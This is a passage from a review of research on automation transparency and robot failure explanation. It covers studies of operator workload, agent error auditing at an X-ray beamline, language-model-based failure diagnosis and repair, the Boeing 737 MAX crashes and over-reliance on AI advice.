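*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft et al., 2023) reports a similar saving of effort among people who managed unmanned vehicles. With greater transparency, participants checked the automation less and decided faster. The paper describes this as a benefit, and it is one as long as the explanation is as good as the check it replaces. In high-risk missions, participants felt a higher workload but checked more, and so became better at rejecting wrong advice.

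### Too much to look at

The clearest evidence that transparency can make people worse at catching errors comes from a different kind of task. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports several experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The models made identical predictions but differed in how many factors they used and in whether participants could see how they calculated a price.

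People who saw the workings of a model with few factors were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people less able to detect and correct the model's large mistakes. The researchers suggested information overload as the likely cause.

The conflict with the Mercado experiment may arise because the evidence of an error lay in different places in the two tasks. In the vehicle task, participants could catch a bad plan by comparing the agent's reasons with a message from their commander. In the apartment task, the warning sign was the apartment's unusual combination of features, and participants who were following the model's arithmetic may have had less attention left to notice it. If that is right, an explanation helps when the error lies in the reasons it displays and can distract when the error lies elsewhere. The inspection robot could make either kind of error. A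 display of its route calculations would help an operator who knows that a passage has closed, but it could distract the operator from the puddle in the camera picture.

Workload measurements give little support to overload as an explanation, plausible though it is. The Mercado, Selkowitz and Wright experiments all found no overall increase on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about effort, although Chen and colleagues had expected more information to mean more work. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise concluded that the benefits of transparency need not come with a higher workload. In the convoy experiment, participants accepted more wrong routes after seeing the age of the report without reporting more effort, a result that fits ambiguity better than overload.

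Some evidence counts against transparency. In one experiment, participants who planned routes for soldiers spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 control-room experiment in which showing the automation's workings overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

An average over many routine decisions can also hide how a display affects workload in an emergency. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, a 2025 review by Saghafian and co-authors, describes how workload suddenly rises when something unexpected happens and the operator cannot understand what the automation is doing. A good display might add a little work every day but remove a lot during an emergency, and a questionnaire after an ordinary session would measure only the added work.

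Time pressure makes this harder. Research cited by Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues suggests that drivers of automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take control. At 100 km/h, the car covers 750 metres in that time. If the driver also has to read an explanation, it has to be short or read earlier. Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested whether the benefits of transparency persist under time pressure, or whether information about action and outcome alone would be enough for an operator in a hurry, as Chen and colleagues had suggested.

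### Showing less, flagging anomalies and choosing the moment

One response to overload is to display less, or to display the same information in a form that people can take in at a glance. Chen and colleagues recommend showing abstract quantities graphically, for example with a vehicle icon that fades as the vehicle's capability drops. Another option is to let each operator choose how much to see, but Tatasciore and colleagues found that people who could choose were no more accurate than people with a fixed display.

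Highlighting anomalies would save the operator from watching normal behaviour. For example, a screen could show an alert only when the laser scanner and the camera give conflicting readings. This works only for failures that the system can detect. If the robot's software cannot tell a reflection from a solid object, it cannot highlight the mistake, and undetected failures are the ones for which the robot most needs a human supervisor. The operator would therefore still need some view of the raw evidence, such as the camera picture next to the scanner's map of obstacles.

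Anomaly warnings can also be mostly false when failures are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 goes wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the failures along with 5% of normal tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, the operator would receive an average of about 50 false warnings and 0.9 real ones. Chen and colleagues name frequent false alarms as a likely reason people stop using automation. Norman raised an early version of this problem when he complained about separate buzzers on every instrument.

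The remaining option is to give the information at a better moment. *Information vs situation* summarises a driving-simulator experiment by Koo and co-authors in which a car announced its automatic braking in advance. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred that message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt more negative about the experience, which again shows that the display drivers prefer may not be the safest one.

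Operators can get some information before the task begins, when it takes no attention away from the work. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had participants avoid collisions in a simulated shipping task with help from an imperfect decision aid. Those told in the instructions which attributes of the task the aid used followed its advice more and performed better overall, although following advice more can also mean following bad advice. For the inspection robot, a line in the training course explaining that the scanner has trouble with reflections might help operators more than a daily message about scanner confidence.

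### Who caught the errors at an X-ray beamline

The experiments so far put one person in charge of one machine, or of a few vehicles and an adviser. Software agents built on language models produce far more text than a person can follow, and they can also check one another. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records in unusual detail how a team of people and such agents worked.

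One scientist used a group of agents to run X-ray measurements on thin films of nanoparticles. A lead agent divided up the work, and specialist agents operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. The team ran three experiments with more than 50 hours of active work. Luthra and colleagues kept every message, then used a language model to trace who had introduced each error, who had caught it and who had fixed it.

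The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the experiment, and caught 41–48%, many of them its own. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, but in the first and third experiments, 18% of all corrections came from the scientist catching someone else's error. The lead agent's catches of others' errors made up a similar share, at 18% and 22%. In the second experiment, the scientist's share fell to 8%, and the specialist agents' share was 42%. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant.

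The agents and the scientist tended to catch different problems. The agents found problems in code, logs and files, and they corrected the scientist's slips, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist more often noticed that a result made no physical sense, usually by looking at the plots. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurement points as close together as 0.01 mm. The lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist noticed on the live map that the points still sat on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent corrected the code.

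The lead agent correctly confirmed the setting, but the setting had no effect. A more detailed account of the configuration would probably have made the scientist more confident in it. The plot exposed the error because it showed what the instrument had actually done.

This example suggests that showing outcomes is a good way to help people notice failures, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much it helps. The scientist had the plots and could read the agents' messages in all three experiments, so there is no comparison with a scientist who had less to look at. The sessions also differed in their goals and in how the agents were set up. For example, the lead agent had a smaller working memory in the second experiment, which may explain why the specialists corrected so many of its statements. Because the scientist was constantly changing the goals of the experiment, they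 also had a reason to look at the results that the supervisor of a routine patrol lacks.

The record also contains only errors that somebody caught. If the team corrected 100 errors, it detected 91% of them if it missed 10, but only half if it missed 100. The audit would produce the same shares in both cases, so they don't measure how likely the team is to notice a given failure. The tracing is also uncertain. A human annotator checked samples of the reconstructed chains and confirmed between 62% and 86% of them. Luthra and colleagues also caution that one scientist at one beamline may not be typical.

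They cite a study by Luo and co-authors that comes closer to testing transparency. It found that failures in AI systems that carry out research were often difficult to detect from the finished manuscript alone, and that auditing worked much better with the full record of the work and the code. But an auditor sets out to find failures and can take as long as needed, while the scientist at the beamline had to notice them as the measurements came in.

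## Finding the cause and repairing it during operation

The right repair for a failure usually depends on its cause. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) uses the example of robot arms that sort radioactive waste in a glovebox, a sealed chamber that people otherwise reach into through thick gloves. An operator might see an arm in the wrong place either because noise in a motor made it drift or because the motor failed. A small correction may be enough to fix the drift, but if the motor has failed, the arm may need repair or replacement.

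They also calculate that if a robot fails at 5% of its tasks, and its attempts to recover also fail 5% of the time, only 0.25% of tasks end in failure. This is optimistic because it assumes that recovering is as easy as the average task. A robot that has misjudged why it failed may well make the same mistake again. If half of its recoveries fail, 2.5% of tasks end in failure.

### What a failure explanation contains

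A failure explanation can cover the action that failed, the circumstances that made it fail, what the robot had done before, and what would fix the problem. For example, a robot might report that it could not open a door because the handle was out of reach after it had parked beside a cabinet, and that someone should move the robot half a metre forward.

Knowing the circumstances of a failure helps to separate causes that produce the same symptom, and knowing the history helps when an earlier mistake caused the failure. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022) gives the example of a robot that stacks four cubes and makes an error in its first action that has no visible effect until after the third. Someone who knew only about the last action would probably put the top cube back, and the tower would fall again.

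It also helps to know what the robot was trying to do. *Guardian* (2025), a system for detecting failures in robot manipulation, distinguishes planning failures from execution failures. A plan may leave out a step, put steps in the wrong order or name the wrong object, whereas in an execution failure the robot attempts a step but does not complete it. Retrying can fix a slipped grasp but not a missing step. For this reason, *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) gives its language model the robot's plan as well as its camera data.

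Researchers have several ways of generating such explanations. If programmers have written down the conditions under which an action works, software can search for those that the failed attempt probably violated, as in *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models* (2021). *Why did I fail?* (2022) instead learns a causal Bayesian network, a model of which variables affect which others and with what probability. When a cube bounces off a stack, the method compares the failed attempt with one that would have worked. The resulting explanation, that the gripper was too far to the left, also indicates how to correct the error.

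Another approach uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to fill in a form. In *Fail-RAG* (2026), the form has a field for each part that could fail, such as the robot arm or the pallet. The model marks each part as normal, anomalous or unknown, names a more specific failure, and explains the reason in free text for the operator. Restricting the status to three options made the model considerably more accurate.

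The most ambitious approach is to have the robot narrate what it is doing as it works. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) describes RONAR, a narration system first presented in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024). RONAR selects key moments from data on the robot's cameras, joints and internal state. A language model summarises the surroundings, the robot's condition and its progress through the plan, then turns each summary into narration, using earlier narration to avoid repetition. Users can choose a brief alert, a fuller description without numbers, or a debugging text. In one example, where a robot drives towards a table, the alert is a single sentence, while the debugging text gives the speed to a tenth of a millimetre per second and the position of each arm segment.

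### Non-experts and a stuck kitchen robot

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which parts of an explanation help people with no training in robotics. A simulated robot with one arm had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons: the object was too far away, too close to other objects, hidden or missing, or the robot was lost or had a fault in its motor controller.

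There were five groups of participants. If the milk carton was hidden, they would learn the following:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and context | It could not find the object because something hides it from view |
| Action and history | It finished scanning the objects around it but could not find the right one |
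| Action, context and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something hides it from view |

The team recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes even without an explanation, leaving 70, with 13 to 15 in each group. Participants first watched three successful runs, then six failures without explanations and twelve more with whatever explanation their group received. For each failure, they had to identify the cause and a remedy. The researchers measured how much each person improved between the two rounds of failures using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong answers.

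Das and colleagues report that participants who received context improved significantly more at identifying the cause than those who received no explanation (p = 0.001) or only information about actions (p = 0.014). These participants also improved more at choosing the remedy than those who received no explanation (p = 0.007), but not significantly more than those who received explanations without context.

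The evidence that including history helps is weaker. Participants whose explanations included history were better at identifying both causes (p = 0.003) and remedies (p = 0.006) than participants who received no explanation. But history may not account for the difference, because these participants also learned which action had failed, and half of them received context. The study reports no significant difference between explanations with and without history.

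The fullest explanation helped most with faults inside the robot, where it improved both diagnosis (p = 0.002) and the choice of remedy (p = 0.044) compared with no explanation. For causes in the robot's surroundings, it significantly improved only diagnosis. This makes sense, since a viewer can see a box in front of the milk but not that a robot has lost track of its position.

The diagnosis scores call for some caution because they partly measure reading comprehension. An explanation with context contains the answer, so someone who reads that the object is hidden only has to match this to the right cause. The remedy score measures something closer to what a robot owner needs, but nobody carried out a repair, the robot had already stopped, and the handwritten explanations were always true.

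*Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), an earlier study by the same team, tested 45 participants with no explanation, the failed action alone, or the failed action with context. Here context did lead to significantly more correct remedies than the failed action alone. Together, the two studies give some, but inconsistent, support to the idea that people repair failures better when they know the reason. Any explanation made participants more confident that they had identified the failed action, but only context made it feel easier to choose a remedy.

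Handwritten explanations are not practical for a robot in use, so the 2021 study also trained a neural network to generate them from the robot's state. In an office that was not in its training data, the network produced exactly the right explanation about 82% of the time on average. It had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others. In a second experiment with 41 participants, the generated explanations improved diagnosis about as much as handwritten ones. For remedies, the improvement over no explanation was statistically significant with handwritten explanations (p = 0.038) but narrowly missed significance with generated ones (p = 0.060).

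With 12 to 15 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that the two were equally good. The researchers also trained ten versions of the network and chose the one that did best on the office recordings, which may have made the result too favorable.

### Later studies with users

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had participants fill a shelf together with a robot. When the robot failed, it explained the problem and how to resolve it, and the person then helped with a handover or finished the task. Success depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation, so a single level of detail is unlikely to suit every failure.

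People's preferences seem to vary less. *RFM-HRI* (2026) studied a medical robot that fetches items and found that 63.9% of participants preferred the robot to tell them about the failure in words. Preferences did not differ significantly between types of failure, which the paper interprets as a sign that some principles are universal. That may be true of preferences, but Khanna's experiment measured whether people resolved the failure.

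Walker reports two experiments in which people used recordings to work out what had gone wrong. In the first, 24 participants examined failures of a household robot that was supposed to put a dirty cup in a sink. They used four displays: video alone, video with all the sensor data, a selection of key moments, and key moments with RONAR's narration. They located and explained the failures more accurately and quickly with the narration than with any other display. Adding all the sensor data to the video did not make them more accurate. The test covered only four failures of one robot, but it suggests that people diagnose failures better with an explanation than with raw data.

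The second experiment used an industrial arm that picks objects from crowded shelves. Twelve people from robotics laboratories and student teams had ten minutes with each of two displays to label the problems in recorded picks. One display also showed causes suggested by software trained on 192 labelled picks, and highlighted the sensor data and moments behind each suggestion. With suggestions, participants found 74% of the problems in the picks they reviewed, compared with 59% without. Their labels were correct at similar rates, 77% with suggestions and 73% without.

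The software was worse at the task than most of the participants, and they soon realised it. One said that even a wrong suggestion tended to be related to the real problem, which made the problem easier to find. A fallible diagnosis can therefore be useful if it directs people to evidence they can check. Several participants complained about suggestions they could not check because the display did not show the underlying data. One preferred to work without suggestions, fearing that they would encourage laziness. All the participants worked from recordings, so these results do not show that an operator would restart a stopped robot sooner.

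Someone restarting a robot can also learn about the cause of a failure by trying different actions. Banerjee (2021), in *Facilitating Reliable Autonomy with Human-Robot Interaction*, found that remote operators sometimes diagnose and repair a problem in parallel, and that each process can influence the other. In one of his experiments, participants chose from 17 actions, watched a video of the robot carrying out their choice, and repeated this until they resolved the failure. They benefited most when the interface suggested both a diagnosis and an action.

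Banerjee also found that the software behind such suggestions can become less accurate after the operator makes a mistake, because the operator's actions strongly affect what the robot then observes. The suggestions may therefore be worst when the operator most needs them.

### Systems that use their own explanations

A system can also use explanations without involving a person. In her 2020 MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Leilani Gilpin proposed a vehicle whose subsystems have to justify their outputs to one another. The vision system, the laser scanner and the part that steers and brakes each have a monitor that checks their output against rules and common-sense knowledge. If the vision system reports a mailbox crossing the road, its monitor rejects the report because mailboxes do not move by themselves.

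Another component then compares the subsystems' reasons. If they conflict, it ranks the claims by a list of priorities, with passenger safety first, and decides which to act on. It stores the argument as a tree, so an engineer can later check what supported the decision and what would have changed it.

One of Gilpin's examples is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept changing how it classified her. In Gilpin's reconstruction, the monitor flags the vision system's changing labels as unreasonable, while the laser scanner consistently detects an object in the way. The vehicle therefore relies on the scanner, slows down and steers away.

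Gilpin tested the design in simulations. The design's main weakness is that subsystems can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the scanner, their reports will not conflict. The rules can also reject something unusual but real, such as a mailbox on a trolley.

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, take a different approach, in which a language model works out what went wrong after the robot has failed at its task. It works in several steps:

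1. Software converts camera images, depth data, sound and the state of the gripper into text, such as "pot is inside robot gripper" or "something drops".
2. It keeps only the moments when something changed, and makes a separate summary of the situation at the end of each step in the plan.
3. The language model, GPT-4, goes through the steps and judges whether the robot achieved each one.
4. If a step failed, GPT-4 reads the earlier events and explains the cause. If every step succeeded but the task did not, it looks for a mistake in the plan.
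5. Given the explanation, the current state and the goal, GPT-4 writes a new plan, and the software replaces each action with the closest one the robot can perform.

In one example, a robot has to boil water. It fills a pot and tries to put it on the stove, but its gripper is empty. The earlier events include the sound of something dropping while the robot was moving to the stove, so GPT-4 concludes that the robot dropped the pot on the way.

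Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated kitchen failures. The table compares the full method with simpler versions:

| Version | Execution failures explained | Execution failures repaired | Planning failures explained | Planning failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.4% | 79.1% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| End-of-step summaries only | 76.7% | 51.2% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Summary written freely by GPT-4 | 55.8% | 65.1% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
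| No step-by-step check | 46.5% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| New plan without an explanation | n/a | 41.9% | n/a | 56.1% |

The percentages imply that the full method repaired 80 of the 100 failures, compared with 50 when GPT-4 had to write a new plan without an explanation. In one failure, the robot could not put its mug in the coffee machine because a cup was already there. GPT-4 planned to move the cup first when it had the explanation, but repeated the original plan when it did not.

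This is fairly strong evidence that an explanation can improve repair, because the comparison removes only the explanation. But a correct explanation does not always lead to a successful repair. For execution failures, the end-of-step summaries led to correct explanations more often than GPT-4's free summary, but to successful repairs less often. An explanation that the pot is missing from the gripper may be true, but the planner can't learn from it that the pot is on the floor by the sink.

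The simulation also made the task easier by supplying perfect information about objects and their states. With real cameras and microphones, the method correctly explained 11 of 16 execution failures and 11 of 14 planning failures. Without sound, it correctly explained 8 of the 16 execution failures. A person controlled the robot to produce the failures in this real-world test, which did not include repairs. Liu and colleagues note that the method assumes nothing else in the room moves, and that it works less well for failures of fine motor control.

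These results date from 2023, and both language models and robots have improved considerably since then. *RoboFAC* (2025) trained a model specifically to analyse robot failures. In two examples, a real robot misses an object because its gripper is poorly aligned, then uses the model's feedback to adjust its position and try again. These demonstrations do not provide a success rate, but they cover the fine corrections that REFLECT handled poorly.

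### Repairs based on the wrong diagnosis

A robot that repairs itself can act on a wrong diagnosis before anyone can question it. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated two robot arms opening a locked door. The door opens only if one arm pushes hard enough while the other has the key turned. If the key arm is late, the sensors on the pushing hand register a normal push against a door that does not open, just as they do when the push is too weak. A robot that relied on those sensors would push harder, although it needed to change its timing.

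Some attempts failed both because the key arm was late and because the push was too weak. In 119 such cases, correcting only the timing opened the door three times, pushing harder without correcting the timing never opened it, and doing both opened it 81 times. When the key arm was late, no passive sensor could have shown whether the push was also too weak, because the required force varied and the robot could not observe it.

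Bonin and colleagues compared methods for repairing 386 robot failures within two attempts. A method that diagnosed a single cause repaired 211. Another checked only whether the robot's hands had acted at the same time and made the matching correction. If that failed, it made both corrections. This second method repaired 297, as many as a method that was given the true cause. The robot could therefore make up for an uncertain diagnosis with a second attempt.

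Knowing the true cause still saved time, as 289 repairs succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 200. A failed first attempt does almost no harm in a simulation, but in a glovebox, a wrong move with a sharp object could tear the sleeve that protects the robot from contamination.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, also found that diagnosis depends on having the right sensor. They simulated an arm that dropped objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or its surface was too slippery. A simple classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from force data. The best of several image classifiers managed only 55%, when guessing would be right about a third of the time. (The simulator did not draw any visual signs of weight or friction, so real cameras might do somewhat better.)

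When given images, none of the six small open vision-language models tested identified the causes of dropped objects more than 40% of the time, a score a model could achieve by always choosing the most common cause. When given the force data as ten lines of text instead, four of the six scored between 46% and 54%.

Whether several of the models gave a diagnosis depended on the layout of the question. One refused to diagnose any dropped object when "cannot be determined" was the last option, but refused at most 6% of the time when it was the first. There were only 35 or 36 test cases for each type of failure, and the models were far from the strongest available in 2026. The results suggest caution about small models that a robot might run on board, but they don't show what the best current models can do.

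Pathak and Krishna also calculate when a robot should act on its own diagnosis. Suppose a repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, choosing the wrong one adds 10, and asking a person adds 3. If the diagnosis is correct with probability p, acting on it has an expected penalty of 11 − 10p. They assume that the person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. The expected penalty for asking is then 6 − 1.5p, which is lower than for acting if p is below about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. For one that is right 80% of the time, the figures are 3 and 4.8.

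The robot also has to understand the reply. When a simulated person answered their questions by naming the cause in the same words as the listed options, four models were right 70% to 81% of the time. When the answers sounded more natural, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", two of the four dropped sharply, one from 79% to 54% and the other from 77% to 48%.

If even a good sensor cannot identify the cause, the explanation should make that clear. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decision aid that suggests actions, explains its reasoning and tells the person when it lacks the data for a recommendation. The "unknown" status in *Fail-RAG* gives the operator similar information. A confident but false explanation would be worse than either message, because it could lead the operator to choose the wrong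 repair.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX crashes, pilots had to cope with a system that failed without an explanation. The software, MCAS, pushed the nose down by changing the angle of the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training.

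Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described both the first crash and the flight before it in its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610. On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. When the plane took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed. The captain handed the flying to the first officer, compared the displays with the standby instruments and correctly concluded that his own display was wrong.

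After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and flipped two switches that cut the power to its motor. When he switched the power back on, the problem returned. He cut it again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. They had worked out which instruments were faulty, but did not know that MCAS existed.

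The crew recovered because the 737 already had a checklist for a "runaway stabiliser". The checklist cuts power to the stabiliser so that it cannot move by itself, which works for many different faults. This flight is a counterexample to the simple model of recovery, in which nobody can repair a failure without finding its cause.

The next morning, a different crew took off in the same plane. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim switches but did not cut power to the trim motor. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

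Since neither crew knew about MCAS, knowledge of it cannot explain why only one survived. The first crew recognised which checklist applied, and may have had help from a third qualified pilot travelling in the cockpit. The committee found that the second crew had trouble with manual flying, checklists and communication, and had shown similar problems in training. But it also concluded that the lack of information about MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond. This is plausible because MCAS worked in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots corrected the trim, whereas the checklist described continuous movement.

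The second crew also lacked an explanation that people could have given them. After landing in Jakarta, the first captain reported the disagreement between the instruments and a warning light in the maintenance log, but he did not mention the shaking control column or the use of the power switches. The engineers therefore worked on other parts, and the next crew did not learn what had saved the previous flight.

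In a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and respond correctly. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor behind it, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with the shaking column and conflicting instruments. The board recommended standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and show pilots which to deal with first. This amounts to recommending better explanations, although the board had not tested whether one would have saved the plane.

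The second crash suggests an explanation would not always have been enough. In November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned 737 MAX operators that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements, and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser checklist. Four months later, the same kind of failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew did cut the power to the stabiliser. But the plane was flying very fast, and they could not move the stabiliser with its hand wheel. The power later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

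That crew chose the recommended remedy but could not complete it, so in the simple model the failure came at the repair stage. Practice in a simulator might have helped them control their speed and learn how heavy the wheel becomes.

Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors' readings and switches MCAS off if they disagree too much. This resembles the consistency check in Gilpin's vehicle, but it only compares two numbers and doesn't use reasons. Pilots also no longer have to diagnose this particular fault while the nose is dropping. The regulator still required them to learn about MCAS and practise handling its failure in a simulator before they flew the plane again.

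## Deciding what to hand over and when to take it back

A team can repair a failure after it happens, but it can also avoid the failure by giving each task to whoever handles it better. If the inspection robot measures radiation well but misreads wet floors, its operator can take the controls at puddles and let it drive itself on dry ground. The operator has to know about the weakness first, and transparency is one way to find out.

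Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, applied this argument to military and rescue robots. He wanted a robot to report how reliable it is in its current conditions. A search robot might report that its sensors are worse at detecting signs of life in mountains. Its human teammate could then send a different machine or a human search party, or let the robot continue and expect less of it. Knowing how the robot reaches its decisions can also help. If the teammate knows that it combines satellite images with data from ground sensors, and learns that the ground sensors are compromised, they can steer it by hand.

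People can over-rely on a machine, accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting its output when it is right. Human-factors researchers also call these misuse and disuse. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) use an invented example to show how one flaw can lead to either. An AI adviser recommends a landing sequence that an air traffic controller cannot understand in the time available. After several such experiences, the controller may start ignoring the adviser, or may follow its recommendations without understanding them.

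Lee and See (2004) concluded in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. For example, a controller who distrusts the adviser may still follow it because there is no time to work out an alternative.

### What good delegation is worth

In an invented example, 80% of cases are routine and 20% are unusual. A robot makes the right decision in 90% of the routine cases and 50% of the unusual ones, while its operator would be right in 75% of both. The robot alone is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. If the operator takes over every unusual case and no routine ones, the team is right 87% of the time.

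Real operators will take back some cases of each type. If *u* is the share of unusual cases they take back and *r* the share of routine cases, the team's score in percent is 82 + 5*u* − 12*r*. Taking back a case gains 25 percentage points if it is unusual but loses 15 if it is routine, and routine cases are four times as common.

| Situation | Unusual cases taken back | Routine cases taken back | Right overall |
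|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Operator alone | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Perfect delegation | 100% | 0% | 87% |
| Explanation that helps to tell cases apart | 70% | 20% | 83.1% |
| Explanation that also raises doubts about routine cases | 70% | 40% | 80.7% |
| General distrust | 30% | 30% | 79.9% |
| General trust | 10% | 10% | 81.3% |

An operator who takes back 70% of unusual cases and 20% of routine ones improves on the robot alone by only about one point. If the same operator takes back 40% of routine cases, the team does worse than the robot alone. The team does better than the robot alone only if the operator takes back unusual cases at least 2.4 times as often as routine ones.

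The last two rows matter for interpreting experiments. An explanation that only made a distrustful operator more trusting would raise the score from 79.9% to 81.3%, even though the operator would be no better at telling which cases the robot gets wrong. If the robot were worse than its operator, the same increase in trust would lower the score. The operator needs an explanation that helps distinguish the cases the robot gets right from those it gets wrong.

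The example assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and ignores the operator's time. It also assumes that the operator chooses by type of case, without looking at the robot's answer. Someone who could compare both answers and pick the right one whenever there was one would do much better, getting 95.5% of cases right if the operator and the robot make their mistakes independently.

### Learning why an aid makes mistakes

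*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, showed a camouflaged soldier. They had help from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. At first, they considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err.

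Lyons cites this as evidence that such information helps people calibrate their trust. But Dzindolet and colleagues also report that the information increased reliance when trust was unwarranted. In terms of the calculation, the students took back fewer cases of every type.

Knowing why an automated aid made past errors can make them seem excusable without helping anyone spot the next one. Being told that the aid "sometimes mistakes bushes for people" might reassure a student who would otherwise have given up on it. But to decide when to rely on the aid, the student also has to recognise the slides on which a bush could look like a person.

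### When the person and the machine are about equally good

Many experiments seem to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than both people alone and people working with the AI. In one study on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. The explanations may have helped only by getting people to follow the AI's more accurate advice more often, as in the last two rows of the table above.

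They therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people working alone. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. For the reviews, participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, so copying the AI was not enough.

Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words supporting the recommended answer or the words supporting each side. For the law questions, it was a short written argument.

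On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.24). On all three tasks, the teams were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations added no measurable improvement.

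The average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. With explanations, people accepted the AI's advice more often whether it was right or wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, as participants caught more of the AI's errors with the explanation than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the AI less.

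They also tried an adaptive display that showed arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. This may be partly because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. An operator who correctly doubts the robot's route gains nothing by taking over unless they can find a safer one.

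### Making the answer cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain such null results by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an AI that estimated the calories in a photographed meal listed the ingredients as its explanation, but guessing the calories in each ingredient and adding them up was no easier than guessing the total.

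They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The first study varied the difficulty of the maze. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder ones, they accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation.

Two further studies varied how hard the explanation was to understand, and easier explanations reduced over-reliance more. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

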